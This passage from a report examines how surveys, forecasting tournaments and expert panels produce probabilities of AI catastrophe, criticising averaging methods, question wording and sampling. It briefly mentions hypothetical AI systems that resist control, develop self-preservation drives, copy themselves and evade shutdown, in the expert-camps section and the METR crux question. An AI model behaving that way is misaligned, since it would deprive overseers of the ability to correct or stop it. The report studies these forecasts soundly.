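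The essay borrowed its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no aliens, but the comparison supports the objection. If a coin toss had decided between 10 billion alien civilisations and none, the average would be 5 billion, but we would need the 50% probability of no aliens to predict whether the sky is empty. For catastrophe, the corresponding number is the probability that it happens, and averaging the risk over all the possible worlds gives that probability.

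The simulation has another problem, which affects the arithmetic mean too. Suppose half the respondents give 10% to both of two steps and the other half give 90% to both. Their estimates of the total risk are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. But the simulation can draw the two steps from different people, so half its simulated worlds pair 10% with 90%, a combination no respondent gave. The risk in those worlds is 9%, which lowers the average to 25%. The essay itself calls its method "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated.

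The result also depends on who answered. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts put the risk at 39% when asked directly, compared with 23% for the whole group. The essay attributes this gap to selection.

Its recommendation to look at the whole spread is still useful. Two funders who both put the risk at 15% may reasonably spend their money differently if only one of them thinks further research could soon show the risk to be near 1% or near 80%. But the spread should supplement the expected probability, and it gives no reason to replace 15% with 1.6%.

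### The humble cosmologist

The arithmetic mean can also produce strange results. The blogger titotal's *[Draft] The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox* begins with an ordinary case. Harriet gives 5% credence to a theory on which AI is almost certain to kill everyone, 70% to one on which the risk is 1%, and 25% to one on which it is one in a trillion. Her overall probability is 5.7%, and about 5 percentage points of that come from the theory she thinks least likely.

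A journalist then asks a cosmologist for the probability that we live in a computer simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. The cosmologist would rather say "I don't know", but agrees to give a probability distribution, with a 1% chance that the risk is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, another 1% for the next factor of ten, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%. The median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the mean is 1 in 230, and the journalist prints the mean as the cosmologist's prediction.

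To test whether anyone would act on the mean, titotal imagines a device that would make the simulators protect us for ever but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. The mean implies that the cosmologist should switch it on, because this would cut the risk to less than a quarter of its current level, but titotal would refuse.

Several readers replied that the problem is the cosmologist's spread, not the mean. Nine tenths of the 1 in 230 comes from the 1% chance that the risk is above 10%. The spread also depends on an arbitrary lower limit, as did the earlier prior that gave equal credence to each factor of ten in the annual risk. If that limit were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, with equal credence for each factor of ten, the mean would be 1 in 2,300.

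The median doesn't solve the problem. One reader pointed out that two people with the same beliefs can get different medians by dividing those beliefs into different scenarios. For example, a mean risk of 10% could come from equal chances that the risk is 1% or 19%, which gives a median of 10%, or from a 10% chance of certain disaster and a 90% chance of no risk, which gives a median of zero.

Another reader thought the journalist's headline was misleading. It would have been more accurate to report that the cosmologist sees a 1% chance that the danger is serious, which is a reason to investigate. If the cosmologist finds even 1% far too high, the cosmologist should lower it before anyone takes an average.

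## How surveys of AI researchers produce their numbers

Pooling rules take people's probabilities as given, but many people have no probability for an event until somebody asks for one. The figure they give then depends partly on the wording of the question and the answer options. Psychologists have measured this effect in estimates about weather, share prices and job applications, and a similar effect occurs in estimates of human extinction.

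### Equal shares of whatever is on offer

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked students about the following week's weather in two ways. Some gave the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day, and others gave the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both wordings describe the same event. The first suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't, and the median answer was 30%. The second suggests seven, one for each day, and the median was 15%, close to 1/7.

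The usual explanation is that people start by giving each possibility they have in mind an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. They are applying the principle of indifference without deciding to, so their answers change with how the possibilities are divided.

Fox and Rottenstreich also asked whether the hottest day would be a weekday, to test whether the second wording simply makes any event seem less likely. That wording instead raised the average answer from 61% to 72%, which is consistent with counting days, since 5/7 is more than 1/2. The wording also affected choices about money. People could take $10 for certain or gamble on winning $50 if General Motors shares rose by more that day than any other stock in the Dow Jones index of 30 companies. When the wording suggested a yes-or-no question, 23% gambled, compared with 11% when it brought all 30 companies to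 mind.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated these experiments with 603 Americans online, using IBM in place of General Motors. The table gives median answers, except in the last row, which gives the share of people who gambled. In each pair, the yes-or-no wording comes first.

| Question | Equal shares | 2003 | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
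| Will Sunday be the hottest day? | 50%, 14% | 30%, 15% | 24%, 15% |
| Will the hottest day be a weekday? | 50%, 71% | 69%, 71% | 60%, 71% |
| Will this applicant get a job offer? | 50%, 10% | 40%, 23% | 70%, 50% |
| Gamble on one stock out of 30? | 50%, 3% | 23%, 11% | 21%, 24% |

Most of the effects were smaller when the experiments were repeated, and the one on gambling disappeared. The original experiments had only 42 to 144 participants each, so they probably overstated people's tendency to favor equal shares. That tendency still appeared in three of the four repeated experiments.

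Training in probability doesn't remove partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found it in five studies, including one of leading decision analysts, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from others. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) describe the study of analysts in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*. Members of the Decision Analysis Society estimated how large the society would be in five years by dividing 100% among five ranges. For half of them, "more than 1,000" was a single range, and its median probability was 12%. For the other half, four of the five ranges were above 1,000, and the median total for those four was 27%.

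Fox and Clemen also asked MBA students where two stock indexes would stand at the end of the year. The students knew nothing about the Jakarta index. Their median probability that it would end at or below 4,000 was 25% when that outcome was one of four ranges and 75% when it was split into three of the four, exactly as if they had given each range an equal share. For the NASDAQ, which they knew fairly well, the same change moved the median from 25% to 50%.

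If each answer is treated as a weighted average of the equal share and what the person would otherwise have said, the weight on the equal share is a rough measure of the pull. That weight is 100% for the Jakarta index, 50% for the NASDAQ and 25% for the decision analysts. Knowledge weakens the pull, but few people know as much about AI catastrophe as decision analysts know about their own society.

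Estimates also depend on whether each possibility gets its own line. Fox and Clemen asked people for the probability that a school other than Wharton would next top a ranking of business schools. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that one option didn't raise the estimates, but giving each school its own line did. A survey that lists five routes to AI catastrophe and adds up the answers will therefore tend to produce a higher total than one that asks about catastrophe once. Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the effect, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports it in people's lower and upper limits too.

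### Fifty-fifty, and one in thirty million

Someone who writes "50%" may not mean a probability. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) found a surplus of answers at exactly 50 in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. The surplus appeared when people could write any number, but not when they chose from a list of explicit options. They concluded that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea.

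A respondent who says "fifty-fifty" instead of estimating the odds differs from one who is drawn to giving each outcome an equal share, because the second does hold a belief about the odds, however badly founded. Both answers are still averaged as 50%. If one respondent in ten writes 50 in place of an estimate, those answers contribute five percentage points to the mean, but they hardly affect the median when most people answer well below 50.

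Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, looked for ways to redistribute the excess 50% answers over the rest of the scale. A simpler safeguard is to ask people what they meant by their answer. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. The same follow-up would suit a question about AI catastrophe, because a 50% from someone who has weighed the arguments looks the same as one from someone who has never thought about them.

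The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known effect of an answer format on extinction estimates. In its survey of 912 college graduates, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, ranging from a coin toss (1 in 2) to the chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

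People seldom use percentages below 1 in daily life, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 2% because those are the smallest figures they think of. The examples could equally have lowered the second set of answers. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Neither median looks like a considered belief. The 2% median for extinction risk is 6,000 times the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, which was one of the examples (1 in 300,000). The other median, 1 in 30 million, is a third of the chance that a given baby becomes president. Few people who had made both comparisons would be comfortable with either figure.

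A change of format would presumably affect researchers who settled on a number years ago much less than it affected the public, and many AI researchers handle small probabilities at work. But the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If the change lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 100, a median of 5% would fall to 1 in 2,000.

### The AI Impacts surveys

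The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon". The figures people usually quote come from the 2023 survey, which is now three years old.

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI research venues, and received 2,778 responses. The 2022 survey had covered only two of those venues and received 738. The 2023 results appeared in a 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and a journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed in October 2025. AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical from one survey to the next, according to its page on the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress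 in AI*, so comparisons between years are fairly safe.

About 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, so roughly 16,000 did not. If those who care about AI risk were more likely to respond, the results overstate the field's concern. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the characteristics they could compare, but they couldn't check whether people who didn't respond held different opinions.

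Non-response is a much larger source of uncertainty than random sampling error. The main extinction question received 1,321 answers with a mean of 16.2%, so random sampling error can't be much more than two percentage points either way. But the mean for everyone invited would be about 7% if the researchers who didn't respond would have averaged 5%, and nearly 24% if they would have averaged 25%.

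### Why the same survey gives 5%, 16.2% and 14.4%

In the main question, respondents gave the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to this report's definition of AI catastrophe. The question set no date by which this had to happen, and they could enter any number. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

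A minority of high answers accounts for the gap between the mean and the median. Half the respondents said 5% or less, contributing at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half must have contributed at least 13.7 points, so their answers averaged 27% or more. The statement "AI researchers put the risk at 16%" therefore gives a figure higher than most respondents' own estimates.

The often-quoted 14.4% is also a mean, but for a version of the question about the next 100 years. Grey and Segerie, like many others, cite it as the average estimate of "extinction risk within 100 years". But the question also covered permanent disempowerment that people survive, so the figure for extinction alone should be lower.

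Respondents to a third version estimated the probability of the same outcome happening because people were unable to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the main question. Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control is one form of the outcome in the main question, so it can't be more probable. Each version went to a random subset of respondents, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the two medians are inconsistent. A likely reason is that naming a cause helps people imagine how the disaster would happen.

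The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates the difference in respondents' answers. People who haven't calculated a probability tend to give a round number such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%, so the median tends to be one of those numbers too. Across the survey's questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged only from 38% to 51%. When that share passes half, the median can go straight from 5% to 10%.

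Rounding can also hide a change of opinion. Suppose 42% of respondents answer below 5%, 16% answer exactly 5%, and 42% answer above it. The median would stay at 5% even if one in fifteen respondents moved from the lowest group to the highest. The survey also asked whether AI would cause an explosive acceleration in technology and in AI itself. Four of the five medians for those questions were the same in 2023 as in 2016, even though ChatGPT was released in between. Opinion may have stayed the same, but medians of rounded answers are a poor way to measure whether it did.

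Asking whether something will happen pulls answers towards 50%, but the 5% median limits how large this effect could have been. If the typical respondent had given 50% a quarter of the weight, as the decision analysts did in their own case, that alone would have produced an answer above 12%. With an answer of 5%, the weight can have been at most a tenth. Most of the researchers were evidently not treating extinction as a 50% chance, though a tenth of the weight would be enough to raise a belief of nearly zero to 5%.

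### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In the survey, forecasts about the same technology differed by decades depending on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

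Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. A gap also appeared in 2016, and it was wider in 2022, when the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so it isn't a fluke of one sample. However, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

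A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. For half the respondents, the survey fixed the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each. For the others, it fixed the years, usually at 10, 20 and 50, and asked for the probabilities. On the question about tasks, respondents put the 50% point 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines the two formats, splitting the difference because nobody knows which is better.

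These gaps matter for estimates of catastrophe by a deadline. The 14.4% figure covers a period of 100 years, which has 76 years left for a researcher who expects machines to surpass people at everything in 2047, but only seven for one who expects it in 2116. If researchers' dates can move by decades depending on whether they are thinking of tasks or jobs, their probabilities of catastrophe within 100 years may well depend on that too.

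### Two camps among the experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey intended to find out why opinions differ. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (10%). Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 100 were doctoral students, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

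The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a tool that its users can control. They tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Respondents in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation that nobody intended. A respondent's view on the off switch is therefore a fair guide to their other answers.

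The camps disagree less about what to do. While 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it.

Field also measured how well respondents knew relevant AI safety ideas. Instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that agents with many different goals would likely seek survival and resources, is central to most arguments for catastrophe. In Field's breakdown, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit the breakdown.) For the alignment problem, 33% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least worried respondents were the least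 familiar with these ideas.

Researchers might worry more if they read more about the subject, but those who are already worried also have more reason to read about it, and some who read the arguments and find them weak never learn the vocabulary. A term can also be unfamiliar to someone who knows the idea behind it. Even in machine learning, 41% of the respondents knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard topic in advanced courses.

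The comparison between professions is even weaker, because the safety researchers' averages probably come from seven people: every average that Field gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the claim that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and academics averaged 2.93.

If respondents fall into two camps, a small change in the sample can move the median a lot. Suppose everyone in the first camp puts the risk at 1% and everyone in the second puts it at 40%. With 55% of the sample in the first camp, the median is 1% and the mean is about 18.6%. With 45% in the first camp, the median is 40% and the mean is about 22.5%. Replacing a tenth of the sample has moved the mean by about four points and the median by 39. Real opinions are more spread out than this, and Field's camps are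 clusters of beliefs rather than of probabilities. Still, the mix of respondents in a divided sample can determine the headline figure, and researchers have little control over that mix when only 10 or 15% of the people they survey respond.

### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented the case at Harvard that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised counterarguments with him for about 35 minutes. They surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

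The question asked before and after the talk came from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which the AI researchers' median answer was 5%. This version also told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Afterwards, the median was in the 60–80% range and the mean was 56.9%.

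Much of that difference reflects who came. People who spend an evening hearing that AI may kill everyone are probably already more worried than average. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls using the same sentence. The added assumption would also raise the estimates of anyone who expects governments to step in, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

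The answer sheet is a further problem. The AI researchers could enter any number, but the Harvard audience chose from seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. If the audience had spread evenly across these ranges, the median would have fallen in the 40–60% range, and 57% of people would have chosen a range at or above 40%. The mean would have been 50.0%, taking the middle of each range as Kestin and Soares did. Before the talk, the actual median was in the same range, the mean was 50.5%, and 57% of people chose a range at or above 40%.

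The same three figures could come from an audience with real opinions centred on 50% or from one with no opinion at all, so they don't show that people ticked boxes at random. People who say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea could also choose the middle range, because it is labelled "roughly a coin flip". Only two ranges lie below 20%, so the sheet could barely distinguish between people who think the risk is small. The AI researchers' median of 5% is on the border between those two ranges.

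The changes during the evening are more informative, since the same people filled in the same sheet before and after the talk. Of the 89, 29 chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 kept the same one. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine moved up and nobody moved down. Among the ten who called themselves experts, nobody moved up and two moved down. People also became more confident in their answers, especially the newcomers.

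An hour of argument from one side, even with a questioner raising objections, can therefore shift a newcomer's probability by 12 points on average. Some of that shift may be politeness towards the speaker, though the answers were anonymous, and some may be a sensible response to good arguments heard for the first time. Either way, a figure that moves so far in an hour is a poor guide to what the same person would think after hearing an equally able speaker on the other side. Two of the ten experts is too few to show that knowledge makes people less receptive, but those who already knew the arguments may well have had less to learn from hearing them again.

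### What a survey median can support

A median is good evidence of what respondents think. The 2023 survey shows that more than a few AI researchers take extinction seriously. Even on the question that drew the least concern, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, which is very unlikely, those respondents would still make up about one in eighteen of everyone invited. The survey also shows that the field as a whole does not expect disaster, since 68% of respondents thought that AI able to surpass people at every task was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones.

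Using the median response as a prior for AI catastrophe itself also requires assuming that respondents know something relevant and that their errors partly cancel. Surveying more people doesn't remove errors that most of them share.

The answers to the timing questions show that AI researchers share errors. If 2047 and 2116 are answers to effectively the same question, at least one group's combined forecast is wrong by more than 34 years, whatever the true date is, even though each group contained hundreds of people. Nobody can tell whether their probabilities of catastrophe are more accurate, because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

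The direction of any shared error is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, see no reason to expect combining forecasts to improve them when most of the forecasters may share biases. They suspect the figures are too high, because people often go into AI research believing that AI can change the world, which makes it easy to believe that AI might also end it. Kestin and Soares point out that the figures could instead be too low, because people who thought AI was likely to kill everyone might not choose to build it, and those who do build it may be too optimistic about making it safe. Both effects are plausible, and no survey has measured either.

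One could try to improve the prior by counting only respondents who know the arguments. Field's results suggest that this would raise the estimate, since respondents who knew the safety concepts were more concerned. But this restriction would also give more weight to people who studied the subject because it already worried them.

A newcomer with nothing better to go on could still reasonably start from the researchers' answers, provided they treat the figure as tentative. Someone who adopts 5% because it was the median answer would have adopted 10% if they had read the result for loss of control instead, and 16% if they had read the mean.

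## How forecasting tournaments produce their numbers

A survey takes minutes to answer, while a forecasting tournament can give people months, make them defend their figures to others who disagree, and pay them for doing it well. If effort, argument and money improve estimates of AI catastrophe, a tournament's figures deserve more weight than a survey's.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

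The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament of this kind from June to October 2022. The institute's survey of the public yielded 2% with one answer format and 1 in 30 million with another. Roughly half of the tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments. Their earlier forecasts were mostly on political and economic questions with answers due within two years. The other participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of risk.

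Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own groups. The organisers then merged the groups, and everyone forecast again. The tournament had 59 questions, many with several dates. The organisers offered prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast better. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which describes these stages, calls the results "the gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, but acknowledges that they may be wrong.

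Tournaments normally score forecasts once the outcome is known, which doesn't work for extinction by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends also using reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. Two panels of accurate forecasters, who can't confer, each predict what the other will say. If each panel expects the other to be careful, its best guess is whatever a careful reading of the evidence supports. In a randomised experiment, forecasts made this way were about as accurate as forecasts scored against the outcome using the Brier score.

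This scoring method gives forecasters no credit for knowledge that nobody else has. A forecaster who has good private evidence for 20% but expects the other panel to say 2% scores best by predicting 2%. Forecasters may also converge on a familiar number whether or not it is right. The tournament's briefing on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%.

The top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal scoring put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, against 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. This supports the lower figure less than it seems to, because people who think the risk is tiny will find it easier to guess that other superforecasters do too.

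### 0.38% and 3%

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

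Neither event matches AI catastrophe exactly. Both leave out a permanent loss of control that most people survive, and the one with the lower death toll includes disasters from which humanity recovers.

The specialists' median probability is 200 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2030, but only eight times for extinction by 2100. The difference between the medians, however, grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. Whether the groups' forecasts converge over longer periods therefore depends on whether one divides the figures or subtracts them.

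For extinction from any cause by 2100, the medians were 1% and 6%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave these figures in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Later in the interview, he quoted them from memory as the figures for AI. He also warned that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

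Differences within each group were far larger than the difference between the medians, so a person's group is a poor guide to their estimate. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Nearly all of the 29 AI specialists who answered gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty.

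The superforecasters' median was lower partly because they expected advanced AI later. When asked in a follow-up question to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. That is still only a third of the specialists' median of 3%, which was not conditional on AGI arriving by 2070.

### Four months of argument

The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found that their beliefs barely converged. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They suggest that people instead looked for confirmation of what they already thought, which is easier when no outcome will prove them wrong. As evidence, they note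 that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Overestimating other people's worry is a mistake, and it fits this explanation. The pattern of extreme forecasts is more ambiguous, because someone without any bias who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people would make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100.

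Another possible reason is that the questions got too little discussion. One superforecaster complained that 59 questions were far too many to argue about properly. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not be typical of their fields. Of the specialists who took part, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and worry about AI is common within it.

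### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and a single topic. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them, and the institute expected them to give estimates above 10%. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each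 had to summarise the other's view.

Participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that leaves either fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI that took permanent control of a populous and prosperous world wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely than a collapse.

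| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

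By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. The sceptics stressed that catastrophe would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned participants stressed that survival requires many things to go right and that nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than people.

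### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers would shift people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The answers were usually due by 2030. They forecast the most promising cruxes and said what their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be if the answer were yes.

One of the best questions for bringing the sides together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

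A person's credence today has to equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic said the METR finding would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance of happening.

Spectacular AI progress alone would have changed hardly anyone's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. AI has since solved famous open problems, but the sceptics had said in advance that such a result would leave their estimate of catastrophe at 0.12%, and the concerned participants had said it would leave theirs at 20%.

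The most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reached 5% by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would move to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

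Rosenberg et al. think the most likely reason is that forecasters assume a trusted colleague who changes their mind has learned something. That assumption is sensible, but it means the eleven estimates on each side are not independent.

### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned participants put it at 88%. Their estimates of danger were also close once the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics' median probability for at least one of these harms was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

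If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant risk each year, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, over 20 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by then. The wider definition must explain some of that difference, and an expectation that the danger comes later must explain the rest, but the question changed both the definition and the period, so the two effects can't be separated. Other answers suggest that timing matters a great deal. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

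The two sides reached their dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. The concerned participants started from cases in which species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans came. These starting points resemble Scott Alexander's two base rates, from inventions and from successor species. They also make the dispute a good example of Elga's deep disagreement, because the two sides differ on many connected questions.

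### How the forecasts have done so far

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 separate forecasts, and it published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
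|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Someone who initially trusted both groups equally could update their weights with Bayes' rule. If the four outcomes were independent, the specialists gave the full set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would raise the specialists' weight from 50% to 98%. But all four outcomes reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models. Treating them as a single event and using each group's average probability raises the specialists' weight to about 72%.

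That extra weight applies to forecasts of AI progress. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress on two measures of green technology, and the climate specialists overestimated it more than the superforecasters did. For example, the specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own field, which made the AI specialists' forecasts more accurate.

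Individuals in both groups easily beat members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. This supports pooling forecasts on short-term questions, although pooling couldn't correct the caution about AI that nearly everyone shared.

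The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy was correlated with their views on extinction, and found correlations close to zero. This record therefore doesn't support the claim that better forecasters side with the sceptics, or with the worried. However, the check could have missed a modest relationship, because there were only 38 questions, several of which depended on the same surprise, and because correlations are harder to find in a select group like this one. Among members of the public, more accurate forecasters did tend to give lower estimates of the risk.

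### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report, found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. If variation means variance, the combined spread is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical individual's. Someone who listens to a single expert will therefore be overconfident, even if that expert is frank about their own doubts.

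The panel has high expectations for AI. In 2025 it gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Even so, AI has improved at software tasks faster than the panel seems to have expected.

In the spring of 2026, panellists forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours. The record had been half that when the survey opened less than three weeks earlier.

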